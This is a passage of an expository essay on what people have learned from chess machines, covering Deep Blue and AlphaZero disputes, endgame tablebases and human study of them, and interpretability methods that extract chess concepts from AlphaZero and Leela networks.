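The opposite error appears in game 4. Deep Blue moved a knight back to c3 and then advanced a pawn in front of its own king with 24.b4. Nunn thought the machine was floundering, and called the pawn move very ugly and the advance reckless. In the second part of Albert Silver's *Komodo 8* (2014), the modern engine Komodo chose both moves and rated the position after 24.b4 as about equal, so the moves were at least playable. But Komodo's analysis supported Nunn's view of the follow-up, 26.b5, and Deep Blue got into serious difficulties later in the game.

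Nunn was also convinced in 1998 that Kasparov had missed a win near the end of that game. Komodo later found a defence, a rook move to h6, which Deep Blue had already prepared, according to its log. Nunn was a very careful grandmaster, but he would have seen his mistake from the log and could have checked the move on a board.

Kasparov's verdict on game 2 is the only one here that a grandmaster is known to have withdrawn, though he had called the move, 37.Be4, inhumanly good for a machine rather than an error. Chess.com's *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* dates the change to an interview in 2016. In *Deep Thinking*, he writes that he "was wrong and owe[s] the Deep Blue team an apology". Later chess engines changed his mind, not any argument from IBM. Within five years of the match, commercial engines on ordinary servers could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves. By the time he wrote the book,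 his laptop rated 37.Be4 slightly above the expected queen move within ten seconds. Because the two ratings were so close, he concluded that everyone, himself included, had overrated the bishop move.

Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, had a similar experience much sooner. In the foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he describes going through the 1997 games with Fritz on a laptop while preparing for a match against that program. When a move depended on deep calculation, Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten, and it usually made slightly better positional decisions than Deep Blue. Kramnik was shocked because he had expected Deep Blue to be much stronger.

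Both men changed their minds after watching an independent program arrive at the same moves. The match is good evidence that a machine could have played the moves, and decent evidence that they were sound. But this evidence took years to become available, and it depended on other people building stronger engines that grandmasters could use at home.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

By 2017 chess engines were known to play at grandmaster level or better, and the arguments about AlphaZero were mostly about whether its match against Stockfish 8 had been fair to Stockfish. In the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported that it won 28 of the 100 games, 25 of them as White, and drew the other 72.

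Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the conditions of its match against AlphaZero. Both programs had exactly one minute for each move, so Stockfish's code for deciding when to spend longer on a move was useless. Stockfish ran 64 parallel searches but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing the positions it had examined, far too little for that many searches. The version was also a year old. Others pointed out that it had no library of opening moves, and the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero ran on Google's special hardware. DeepMind had published ten games from the match, all AlphaZero wins.

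The full paper, published in *Science* in December 2018, reported a new 1,000-game match that addressed most of these complaints. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds a move, so Stockfish could decide how long to spend on each move. It ran on 44 processor cores with 32 gigabytes of memory, a set-up modelled on a computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with an opening library, though the library did help Stockfish win more games. The hardware complaint is harder to answer because the two programs run on different kinds of chip and there is no neutral way to equate them. But AlphaZero still beat Stockfish when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

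AlphaZero took 64% of the points in the first match and about 57% in the second, which correspond roughly to leads of 100 and 52 Elo points. The poor conditions in the first match may not explain the whole difference, because longer games between strong engines produce more draws anyway. Even so, the critics were right that the first match was a bad measure of AlphaZero's lead, though any who expected the lead to disappear were wrong.

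One of the ten games from 2017 shows the style that made AlphaZero famous. Playing White, it gave up a pawn in the opening and placed a knight on h6, next to the black king. Only the bishop on c1 protected the knight. On move 18, Stockfish blocked the bishop's diagonal by pushing a pawn to g5, so the king could now take the knight.

AlphaZero, playing White, could have retreated its knight to g4, where the queen would have defended it. Instead it played 19.Re1, a quiet rook move to the open e-file, and let Stockfish take the knight. This left AlphaZero a knight and a pawn behind, or four points, with no checkmate in sight. Over the next few moves it attacked the g5 pawn with 20.h4, developed its bishop to e3 and brought its other rook to d1, attacking Black's queen. Stockfish moved the queen to a3. AlphaZero then gave check with its queen on h4 and, on move 26, retreated it to h1, in the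 corner of the board.

The queen was useful in the corner, where it supported a bishop move to e4 that forced an exchange of bishops. When Black recaptured on g6 with its h-pawn, the h-file opened in front of the white queen, and AlphaZero brought a rook to it as well. Black's queen had to retreat to g8. Black was still a piece ahead but got little use from it, because its remaining knight and one of its rooks were on their starting squares. The knight first moved on move 36, and three moves later AlphaZero won the rook, which had never moved. That evened the point count, but White's rook was much better than Black's knight, and AlphaZero won on move 56.

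Peter Heine Nielsen, a Danish grandmaster and Magnus Carlsen's trainer, said when he first saw the published games that he had always wondered how a superior species would play chess, and now felt he knew. Demis Hassabis, a strong junior player before going into AI, described the play as chess from another dimension. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who later studied many more games for the book *Game Changer* (2019) with Natasha Regan, sounded less mystified. He compared the experience to finding the notebooks of a great player of the past, and the book explains the sacrifices in ordinary chess terms, such as restricting the opponent's pieces and exposing the king. Kasparov, writing in *Science* alongside the 2018 paper, was pleased to see a dynamic style like his own.

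AlphaZero got a much warmer welcome than Deep Blue, perhaps partly because its sacrifices did not look very wrong to grandmasters. Giving up a piece for a lasting attack is an old and admired way to play. It goes against the standard point values of the pieces, which engines had long followed more closely than people. A quiet retreat, such as AlphaZero's queen move to c1, is harder for people to evaluate.

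The result also does not show that 19.Re1 was the best move. Stockfish was playing under the conditions that Romstad criticised and may have made a mistake later in the game. The ten games also would not have included one that AlphaZero lost or drew after a similar sacrifice. A fairer test would be to play many engine games from the positions after 19.Re1 and after the knight's retreat, and compare the scores.

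## Endgame tablebases: proven moves that nobody can explain

A stronger engine can provide evidence for or against a surprising move, but its evaluation is still an estimate. An endgame tablebase is a database that gives, for every chess position with only a few pieces left, the result with best play by both sides and the moves that achieve it. These moves are provably correct, so when one looks strange to an expert, the only open question is why it works.

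### Working backwards from checkmate

A program builds a tablebase by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backward. The endgame of king and queen against a lone king has fewer than 40,000 distinct positions, if rotations and reflections of the board are counted as the same position.

The program first marks every position where Black is checkmated. In one, White's king is on c6, the queen is on b7 and Black's king is on b8. In another, White's king is on c6, the queen is on d7 and Black's king is on d8.

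Next, the program looks for positions in which White can move into one of these mates. Suppose White's king is on c6 and the queen is on h7. If Black's king is on b8, the queen mates on b7, and if Black's king is on d8, the queen mates on d7. The program marks both positions as mate in one.

If Black's king is on c8 with Black to move, it can go only to b8 or d8. White mates in one after either move, so the program marks this position as lost for Black, which it does only when every Black move loses. When it is White's turn, one winning move is enough for the program to mark the position as won.

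If White's king starts on c5 instead and it is White's turn, moving to c6 reaches the position the program has just marked, so White mates in two. The program repeats these steps until it finds nothing new to mark, and the remaining positions are draws.

When both sides have enough material to win, the program does the same for Black's mates. It also needs the tables for smaller endings, because a capture leads into one of them. Each extra piece other than a pawn multiplies the number of positions by about 60. The first complete set of tables for seven pieces, counting the kings, appeared in 2018 and covers about 424 trillion positions. Nobody has completed the set for eight pieces.

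A tablebase's proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, thought that the only way to validate such a database was to build another from scratch and compare the two. Several programmers have since built their own tables for the same endings, so an error in one should show up as a disagreement with the others. Many tables also ignore the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so a proven win can be a draw in a tournament.

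### Two endings that experts had misjudged

In 1851, Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defence for a king and knight against a king and two bishops. The knight stands diagonally next to a corner square, on b7 for example, with its king nearby. Kling and Horwitz thought the bishops usually won, but not against this set-up, and later authorities agreed. The English grandmaster Raymond Keene won the ending in a tournament at Alicante in 1975, in a game that lasted 17 hours. Keene calls it "fiendishly complicated" in *Brace of bishops*.

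A fortress is a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break. John Roycroft, an endgame specialist who edited the magazine EG, showed in 1972 that the bishops could force Black out of Kling and Horwitz's corner fortress, but he thought Black could probably set up the same defence in another corner.

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who built the chess machine Belle, later asked Roycroft which five-piece ending to compute, and Roycroft chose two bishops against a knight. EG's *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983) announced the result. The bishops win in all but some exceptional positions, although they can take 66 moves to capture the knight. They drive Black out of the corner and prevent Black from rebuilding the defence elsewhere.

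Roycroft warned in the article that computers working in unexplored territory "should not be trusted blindly", but he found this demonstration convincing. The printed line went through the Kling and Horwitz position and showed how White breaks it. That position had kept the question open, and Roycroft could now check the machine's solution to it.

Thompson's tables also showed that a queen beats two bishops from most positions, although experts had thought this endgame was a draw. The win may take 71 moves. The bishops have only one fortress, which Lolli had described in the 1760s.

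In 1988, FIDE extended the fifty-move limit to 75 moves for six endings in which tablebases had found wins that took more than fifty moves. It restored the old limit in 1992.

### Wins hundreds of moves long

The longest forced mate takes 28 moves with three pieces on the board (counting kings and pawns), 43 with four, at least 115 with five, 262 with six and 549 with seven. The seven-piece record dates from 2012. For eight pieces, Marc Bourzutschky found a position in 2021 where the winner needs 584 moves just to reach a decisive capture or promotion. The search was partial, so longer wins may exist.

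People usually judge a long plan by whether it seems to be making progress, but that helps little in these endgames. In one position where White mates in 200 moves, White does not move its pawn until move 119. Roycroft found a similar problem in the much shorter wins with two bishops, where Black often seems about to escape and White's play shows "excruciating slowness and mystery".

The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the six-piece wins that Lewis Stiller computed around 1991. Krabbé thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner, and compared the experience to being shown the meaning of life "but it's in Estonian".

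### Walter Browne's two games

In 1978, the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook. Belle defended, using Thompson's table for the ending. Players already knew that the queen should win, and Edward Freeborough had edited a 130-page book on the subject in 1895. From any winning position, the queen's side can checkmate or capture the rook within 31 moves.

After 45 moves, Browne saw that he would not capture the rook within 50 and conceded a draw. He studied the ending and returned later that month for a second game from a different position. This time he captured the rook on the 50th move.

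In *Browne v Belle*, DavidMMIX recommends studying the last 16 moves of Browne's win, in which Browne repeatedly used zugzwang. A player in zugzwang would be safe if they could pass, but every legal move makes their position worse.

Browne's study may well have helped, but two games are weak evidence. The starting positions differed, and the first game had also given him practice against Belle. He still used at least 19 more moves than necessary. Belle was an unusually hard opponent because it always chose the defence that held out longest. A grandmaster who learned from books and human games may never have met some of those defences.

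### Roycroft against the database

Roycroft was a good candidate for learning directly from a tablebase. He had claimed to have mastered rook against knight, and when Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett tested him on winning positions in 1980, he played every move perfectly. For a harder test, he chose two bishops against a knight. The experiment was part of a programme Donald Michie ran at the Turing Institute in Glasgow.

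In October 1984, Roycroft began studying the ending with any help he liked except the database, though he could use 12 lines already taken from it. The researchers measured his play against the database, then gave him unlimited access to it and measured his play again. For any position, the database listed the best moves and the number of moves remaining, but not why those moves were best.

Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that Roycroft could not master the whole ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery". Roycroft was the only pupil, and nobody studied for the same time without the database, so the experiment could not separate the database's effect from that of extra practice. Schut and colleagues later used a similar before-and-after design to teach grandmasters from AlphaZero's lines.

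Roycroft was able to divide the longest wins into five phases. White first spends about 12 moves freeing a trapped bishop or king. Black then retreats to the corner defence over about 14 moves, and White needs roughly eight more to break it. For about the next 23 moves, Black's king and knight run around the board while White gradually confines them. White wins the knight in the last dozen moves.

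The description gives a player clear goals for most of the win. For the fourth phase, about a third of the total, it explains what White must achieve but offers little help in choosing a move. Roycroft noted that no textbook covered this part.

### What three masters saw in the same 71 moves

Michie's team then tried queen against two bishops, which they expected to be even harder for people to understand. Roycroft sent 13 masters and endgame analysts one of the longest wins, which took 71 moves, and asked them to describe its main features. Four were grandmasters: Pal Benko, John Nunn, Jon Speelman and Jan Timman. His letter included his five phases for the bishops and knight as an example.

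Only three people replied, and Michie and Hayes-Michie printed their answers anonymously. One saw no distinct phases, thought the white king did little, and was struck by how often the queen suddenly moved far away from the black pieces. Another divided the win into three phases, of 10, 33 and 28 moves, and compared the queen to a sheepdog driving sheep into a pen.

The respondent who wrote the longest reply also found phases, but put the boundaries at different moves. They considered the king's advance essential and recognised every manoeuvre they had noted. White pins pieces, attacks from a new direction and creates zugzwangs, all of which players had used long before computers. But the respondent could not find a rule for choosing the right manoeuvre at each point, and suspected that none existed.

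The same respondent doubted that the phases were "really there", and wrote, "To teach, we shall devise patterns, real or imaginary." An imaginary pattern might still help a pupil remember what to do. All three people knew that every move was correct, but they explained the win differently, disagreeing about whether it had phases and how much the king contributed. Nobody tested whether any of the descriptions helped a player win.

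Michie hoped that programs could find the concepts instead. His colleague Stephen Muggleton wrote one called CIGOL, which looked for patterns in examples and submitted them to a person for approval. In a demonstration, it received two illegal positions in which the kings stood diagonally next to each other. Its first proposed rule was too broad, and the user rejected it. The kings were on rows 4 and 5 in one example and rows 5 and 6 in the other. CIGOL then grouped these pairs into a new relation, which the user named "adjacent" when prompted.

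Michie and Hayes-Michie saw the user's approval as a way to keep the program's concepts comprehensible. Requiring approval would also remove any correct concept that the user failed to recognise, which could be a serious loss in the harder endings. At the end of 1988, the researchers were still working on the rules for legal positions with a king and rook against a king, and were far from tutoring experts in the endings that had defeated them.

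### Michie's criterion and recent experiments

Michie set out his criterion for "ultrastrong" learning in the same year. A "strong" system, one class below, states what it has learned in an explicit symbolic form, such as a set of rules. An ultrastrong one also teaches those rules to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied only the training data, as *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) puts it. Researchers can express this as a difference between two groups tested on new problems:

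benefit = average score with the machine's explanation − average score after studying the examples alone

The system meets the criterion if the benefit is reliably above zero. A tablebase alone cannot meet it, because it supplies only examples. Roycroft was in effect in the comparison group, though he had hundreds of millions of examples to consult.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first successful demonstration, in 2018, that people could use a concept learned by a program. Participants could not reliably work out a concept about relationships from examples, but they could apply it to new cases when they received the program's definition.

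An explanation can also do harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) tested explanations of strategies for simple two-player games. Compared with people who taught themselves, those who received a sufficiently simple machine-learned theory did significantly better, but those who received a theory that was too complex did significantly worse, even though a program had learned it successfully.

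Michie anticipated this problem with the idea of a "human window", which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes as covering programs that balance memory and calculation in a way people can understand. A tablebase falls outside the window because it requires almost no calculation but an enormous memory. Searching for a 71-move win from the rules of chess also falls outside, since it needs little memory but an enormous amount of calculation. A teachable strategy has to be short enough to remember and easy enough to apply at the board.

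*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial of explanations written by language models. The trial taught people to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit. The best first test divides the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a four-four split provides one bit of information, while a one-seven split provides about 0.54 on average. A program learned this strategy from examples, and language models turned it into plain English.

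Of the 144 participants in the analysis, 40 taught themselves, 62 read the models' explanations and 42 read short explanations by experts. All of them then chose tests for circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks.

Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, Ai and colleagues found that the experts' explanations produced much better scores on circuits than self-study did, while the models' explanations had no detectable benefit. The researchers examined several subgroups after the main result was negative, so this finding needs another trial. The language models were from early 2025, and current ones may explain better.

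The trial is still a reason to be wary of judging explanations by how good they look, because language models' ratings did not predict what the participants learned. Three models, two of which had also written explanations for the study, had rated the longer, machine-written explanations highly and preferred explanations of this kind to templates that had successfully taught people in earlier studies.

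### Which results became rules

Nunn, who analysed Deep Blue's games against Kasparov, wrote three books based on tablebases, covering rook endings, minor-piece endings (those with bishops or knights) and endings without pawns. For queen against rook, he sorted the defences by where the rook stands and described how the side with the queen forces the defender from one defence to the next. The aim is to reach the Philidor position, which players have known since 1777. In it, White has a king on c6 and a queen on a5, and Black has a king on b8 and a rook on b7.

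If it is Black's turn, the rook has to move away from its king, and the queen soon wins it with a check that attacks both pieces. If it is White's turn, the queen checks on e5, checks again on a1 and returns to a5, which leaves the same position with Black to move. A player can remember this and work out the rest.

Some of the steps leading there are harder to accept. Against one stubborn defence, with the rook on the third row from the edge, the winning move is to retreat an advanced queen to f4. From there the queen can give the checks that eventually win the rook, though the retreat looks like a loss of ground.

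The ending remained difficult even for leading grandmasters after the rules were in print. In 2001, Peter Svidler had a queen against Boris Gelfand's rook and could have won in 13 moves, but the game ended in a draw under the fifty-move rule. Two other leading grandmasters, Alexander Morozevich and Dmitry Jakovenko, reached the same position with colours reversed in 2006 and also drew.

Verdicts and fortresses were easier to teach. A player with a queen against two bishops can learn to keep playing for a win and to prevent Lolli's fortress. One of the anonymous masters considered this the computer's main contribution, because players who once would have agreed to a draw now had a reason to continue. A player defending with two knights against a queen can learn to put the knights side by side, with their own king between the knights and the enemy king.

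People could learn from the tables mostly which positions to aim for and which to avoid. They had much more trouble learning how to get there when the route was long. Two bishops against a knight was an intermediate case, because Roycroft could state the goals but had only partly acquired the skill that the fourth phase required. In queen against two bishops, people recognised the individual manoeuvres but didn't understand their order, so a strange move in such a win need not contain a new idea.

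Players still have to look up the mates that take hundreds of moves. In correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move, the international federation has let them claim a win or a draw from six-piece tables since 2014 and from seven-piece tables since 2020. They do not have to show they could play the moves themselves.

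## How new chess concepts were extracted from AlphaZero

A tablebase stores each position separately, so its moves need not follow from any general idea. AlphaZero's neural network, however, has to evaluate positions that never came up in training, and the features it calculates to do so might include ideas that people could learn.

### Familiar ideas inside the network

Researchers first searched AlphaZero's network for standard chess concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including Vladimir Kramnik, reported this work in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022).

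The network processes a position in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. To find out whether a layer encodes the bishop pair, for example, the team labelled positions from human games 1 if the player to move had both bishops and 0 if not. They then fitted a probe, a formula that gives each activation a weight and adds up the results, to predict the label. If the probe also predicts the label correctly for new positions, the layer contains the information in a simple form.

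McGrath and colleagues used probes to look inside AlphaZero's network for the parts of Stockfish 8's scoring formula, such as king safety and mobility, and for 116 concepts they programmed themselves. The probes predicted many of these concepts well, though not perfectly. They usually did badly when given the raw description of the board or the network before training, so AlphaZero must have learned to calculate the concepts. Many became predictable about 32,000 steps into a training run of a million. The piece values that best matched AlphaZero's evaluations settled close to the ones beginners learn.

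A probe shows that information about a concept is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. For example, Stockfish's imbalance term scores how different combinations of pieces match up. Probes could find it in AlphaZero's early layers but not at the end of the main stack of layers, and it barely helped predict AlphaZero's evaluations.

For most concepts, accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network, and for some it later fell. The later layers might only be using features calculated earlier to choose a move, or they might be calculating features that matched none of the team's concepts. When McGrath and colleagues looked for patterns in the activations without using human labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. The team ended by asking whether researchers could "learn something new" from the network.

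### Choosing positions and lines

Schut and colleagues tried to extract new chess concepts from AlphaZero. They wanted ideas that it had learned late in training, since it had probably learned the basic ones earlier. They took two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, and searched AlphaZero's games for positions where the two policy networks ranked different moves first.

When two versions of AlphaZero favor different moves, the stronger version isn't necessarily right. McGrath and colleagues found that separate training runs could favor different moves in the Ruy Lopez, a very common opening. Two runs gave a knight move by Black a prior probability of about 90%, while two others gave it less than 8% and favored a pawn move. Many experts consider the two moves equally good.

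For each position, Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's tree search and compared AlphaZero's preferred line with inferior lines from the same search. In the position where AlphaZero prefers Qc1, for example, an inferior line might begin with the capture on h5. The team ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero might have chosen between them arbitrarily. This should remove many disagreements like the one in the Ruy Lopez.

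The team assumed that a preferred line either increases something useful, such as the activity of the pieces, or avoids something harmful, such as losing a piece. Some inferior lines diverge from the preferred one at the first move and others later. Each extra comparison helps exclude explanations that fit the first pair of lines by chance.

### Finding the concept vector

A concept vector contains one number for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding up the products gives the position a score for the concept, written v·z. The team looked for a vector that scores the preferred line at least as high as the inferior ones at every step:

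minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t, j) for every step t and every inferior line j

Here z⁺(t) stands for the layer's d activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t, j) for those after t moves of the inferior line that branches off at step j. For a concept that the preferred line avoids, the inequality is reversed.

Minimising the sum sets most of the numbers in the vector to zero, so the score depends on few activations. Schut and colleagues do this to try to leave out anything irrelevant to the concept, which they define as a "unit of knowledge".

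The problem, as Schut and colleagues state it in both the article and the 2023 preprint, has a useless solution in which every number in v is zero. Both sides of each inequality are then zero, and the sum is as small as possible. The team found non-zero vectors, so its program must have included another condition. A common choice is a margin, which requires the preferred line to score at least 1 higher.

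Suppose a layer has only two activations. At the first step, the preferred line's activations exceed the inferior line's by (2, 0.5), and at the second step by (1, −0.5). With a margin of 1, the conditions are:

2v₁ + 0.5v₂ ≥ 1

v₁ − 0.5v₂ ≥ 1

The solution with the smallest sum is (1, 0). The first activation gets all the weight because it is higher in the preferred line at both steps, while the second is higher at one step and lower at the other.

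In the real problem, the vector has 16,384 numbers to adjust, one for each activation in layer 19, which is one of the two layers the team searched. Comparing a ten-step line with six inferior ones gives at most 60 inequalities for the vector to satisfy. With so few conditions, a suitable vector will nearly always exist, even if AlphaZero had no general reason for its choice, so finding one is almost no evidence of a concept.

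The vector is more interesting if it also fits other positions, so the team ran searches on a larger collection. The positions where the same vector favoured the preferred line at every step became the concept's prototypes.

Some prototypes will fit by luck. A meaningless vector would favour the preferred line about half the time at any single step. If ten steps were independent, it would favour that line at all ten in about one position in 1,000, or roughly 100 false prototypes in 100,000 positions. Successive positions in a line resemble each other, so the true number would be higher.

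### Testing whether another network can learn the concept

If the prototypes share an idea, studying some of them should help with the others. Schut and colleagues tested this on earlier versions of AlphaZero before involving any people.

For each candidate concept, the researchers looked for a student that could play chess but did not know the concept. They chose the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's first choice of move on less than 20% of the concept's prototype positions. They randomly divided these positions into training and test sets. The student learned to match the final version's move probabilities on the training set, and the researchers measured how often the two agreed on the test set. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

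Students learned much faster from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they agreed with the final version of AlphaZero as often as AlphaZero did after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

Students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes therefore seem to have been good teaching material in general, which could explain some of the improvement on the test set. A stricter control would train a student on one concept's prototypes and test it on another's.

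Schut and colleagues report that 97.6% of the candidate vectors failed at this stage. They give this figure when describing the rule for choosing the student, so it is unclear how many of the vectors a student tried and failed to learn.

AlphaZero's own choices counted as correct, as they did in the grandmasters' puzzles, so a student could pass by learning AlphaZero's mistakes. Playing out games from the prototype positions, with and without AlphaZero's plan, would better test whether the idea is sound.

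### Testing whether the concept is new

A concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero lacks may still be familiar to people. To look for concepts that are new to people, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. They ran positions from both sets of games through AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. If three positions produce the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the rank is 2, because the third list is the sum of the first two.

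| Part of the network | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games vary in 412 more directions than the human games, a difference of about 5%. The difference is smaller at layer 23, which belongs to the policy output. The team searched these two layers for concepts.

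Schut and colleagues informally treat rank as a stand-in for the number of concepts, but a direction may not correspond to any idea, and a slight variation adds as much to the rank as a large one. The totals also don't show how much the two sets of directions overlap. Human games have the lower total but could still contain directions that AlphaZero's games lack.

AlphaZero's games might also have a higher rank because their positions are more varied. The team responds that the human games have a slightly higher rank at the input. But the input mainly records which piece stands on which square, and two sets of games can be similar in that respect even if one has far more unusual combinations of pieces. It would help to know how much the rank differs between two samples of human games, and whether games between weak engines also have a higher rank than human ones. The rank difference is a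 reasonable guide to where to look for new concepts, but weak evidence that they exist.

The second filter examines each vector separately. The team used singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a table of numbers, on the activations from each set of games. They then rebuilt the concept vector as closely as possible from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = error with k human directions − error with k AlphaZero directions

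Suppose the vector is (0.6, 0.8), the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). Reconstructing the vector from the human direction leaves an error of 0.8, and reconstructing it from AlphaZero's leaves an error of 0.6. The novelty score is the difference, 0.2. The team kept a vector only if its score was positive for every value of k they tried.

This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one. Of 1,000 candidates, the two filters together would leave 17 or 18.

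The novelty filter is the easier of the two to pass. The vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so they would tend to fit the directions from those games better even if the ideas were old. A vector can also pass when the human directions rebuild it almost as well as AlphaZero's do. Human games include only what people played, and grandmasters may know an idea but reject it, or see it in analysis and never get the chance to use it. Passing the filter therefore suggests that people rarely play this way, but not necessarily that they lack the concept.

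### What the method assumes

The method can find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it will miss others, but note that simple directions have worked well in many kinds of network.

A concept vector can also mix ideas. In *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis that includes the AlphaZero work, Schut (2025) studied concept vectors in image-recognition networks. When red objects and triangles appeared together more often in a set of artificial images, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more alike. Redness then scored higher on a standard test of its importance in recognising striped triangles. Similarly, if AlphaZero often moves its queen across the board in positions where it also gives up a pawn, one vector could combine the two ideas.

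The team also looked for one concept behind each plan, although they acknowledge that a plan may have several. A plan might first restrict an enemy knight and later attack the king. A single vector that has to favour the preferred line at every step may then represent neither part well.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) tried a related method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with AlphaZero's design. The method split the network's activations into simpler features, some of which seemed to track rook threats or piece safety. A probe then used the features to tell preferred lines from inferior ones. On new examples, its F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses, was between 0.54 and 0.58. Guessing would score about 0.5, assuming equal numbers of both kinds of line.

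Poupart's probe had to work for all positions at once, whereas the AlphaZero study fitted separate vectors and discarded most of them, so Poupart's result doesn't contradict the study. It does suggest that no simple direction distinguishes good plans in general.

The method produces a vector and a set of positions, but no description of the concept they represent. Schut and colleagues drew a graph relating one vector to concepts that people had labelled. The graph linked it to space, meaning the area of the board that a side controls, and to recapturing pieces. These links don't explain what is new about the concept, and the team concedes that it is "not immediately clear" what two of its prototypes have in common.

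The first filter favours ideas that a neural network can learn from a few examples. The student network had the same design as its teacher and had learned from the same kind of games. A grandmaster has neither advantage but knows far more about how other people play. The filter may therefore keep ideas that people can't learn and reject some that they could. The four grandmasters later improved on 8 of the 13 concepts they studied, so passing the filter did not guarantee that a person would learn the idea.

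This selection also limits what the study can show about machine knowledge as a whole. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "alien concepts" for concepts that affect a machine's calculations but that humans could never understand, and conjectures that none exist. Successfully teaching the surviving AlphaZero concepts would only weakly support this conjecture, because the team had already removed nearly everything hard to teach.

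### Later work on finding concepts

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for six human concepts in a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. The concepts included knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away) and control of the centre. In early layers, concept vectors detected well-defined concepts with 80–85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically 50–65%.

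Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". But the disappearance of old concepts from those layers is not evidence that new ones have replaced them. The layers may simply drop information that is no longer needed for choosing a move, which could also explain McGrath and colleagues' results.

Their other experiment raises a problem for any concept vector. They collected 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. Vectors fitted to ordinary chess recognised knight outposts with 84% accuracy in ordinary positions but only 72% in Chess960. The vectors had apparently picked up some features of the positions where outposts usually occur, as well as the outposts themselves. The network also plays Chess960 far worse than ordinary chess, which may explain part of the drop. Schut and colleagues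 drew both their training and their test prototypes from ordinary chess, so their results don't show whether the new concepts would carry over to positions like these.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a recent Leela network in more detail. They trained simplified substitutes for its layers, in which only a few features are active at a time. They guessed what some features detected, wrote a rule for each guess and checked it on many positions. One feature seemed to detect squares where the enemy queen threatened checkmate. The rule for this feature held for 67% of its activations, but the feature was active in only 10% of the cases that fitted the rule.

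Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual units. However, the rules all use existing chess terms, so a feature that detected something new would be hard to write a rule for and would probably stay unnamed.

The method may be more useful for finding errors. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. Without search, the network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that exaggerated the importance of defensive duties connected with a pawn on g2. They supported this explanation by altering features and observing how the move probabilities changed.

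An evaluator could use such an account to see why a program chooses a bad move. Here the mistake was obvious, because anyone can check a mate in one. A harder test would be a position like the one with Qc1, where people don't know in advance whether the program is right.

Finding a sound idea in a network also doesn't prove that the idea determined the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a case in Leela where learned habits override the network's ability to look ahead.

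### Giving machine concepts names

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need new words for what machines have learned. It cites the AlphaZero concepts as examples of ideas that were alien but learnable.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to make such words for language models. They added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it, using examples with a shared property, such as flattery or incorrect answers. They then asked the model what the word meant. One description of the word for incorrect answers began with "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

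Hewitt and colleagues checked descriptions by giving them to a model and measuring whether they produced the intended behaviour. Some descriptions passed even though they contained words that seemed to people unrelated to the property. They call these words "machine-only synonyms". A description can therefore work for a machine without teaching a person anything.

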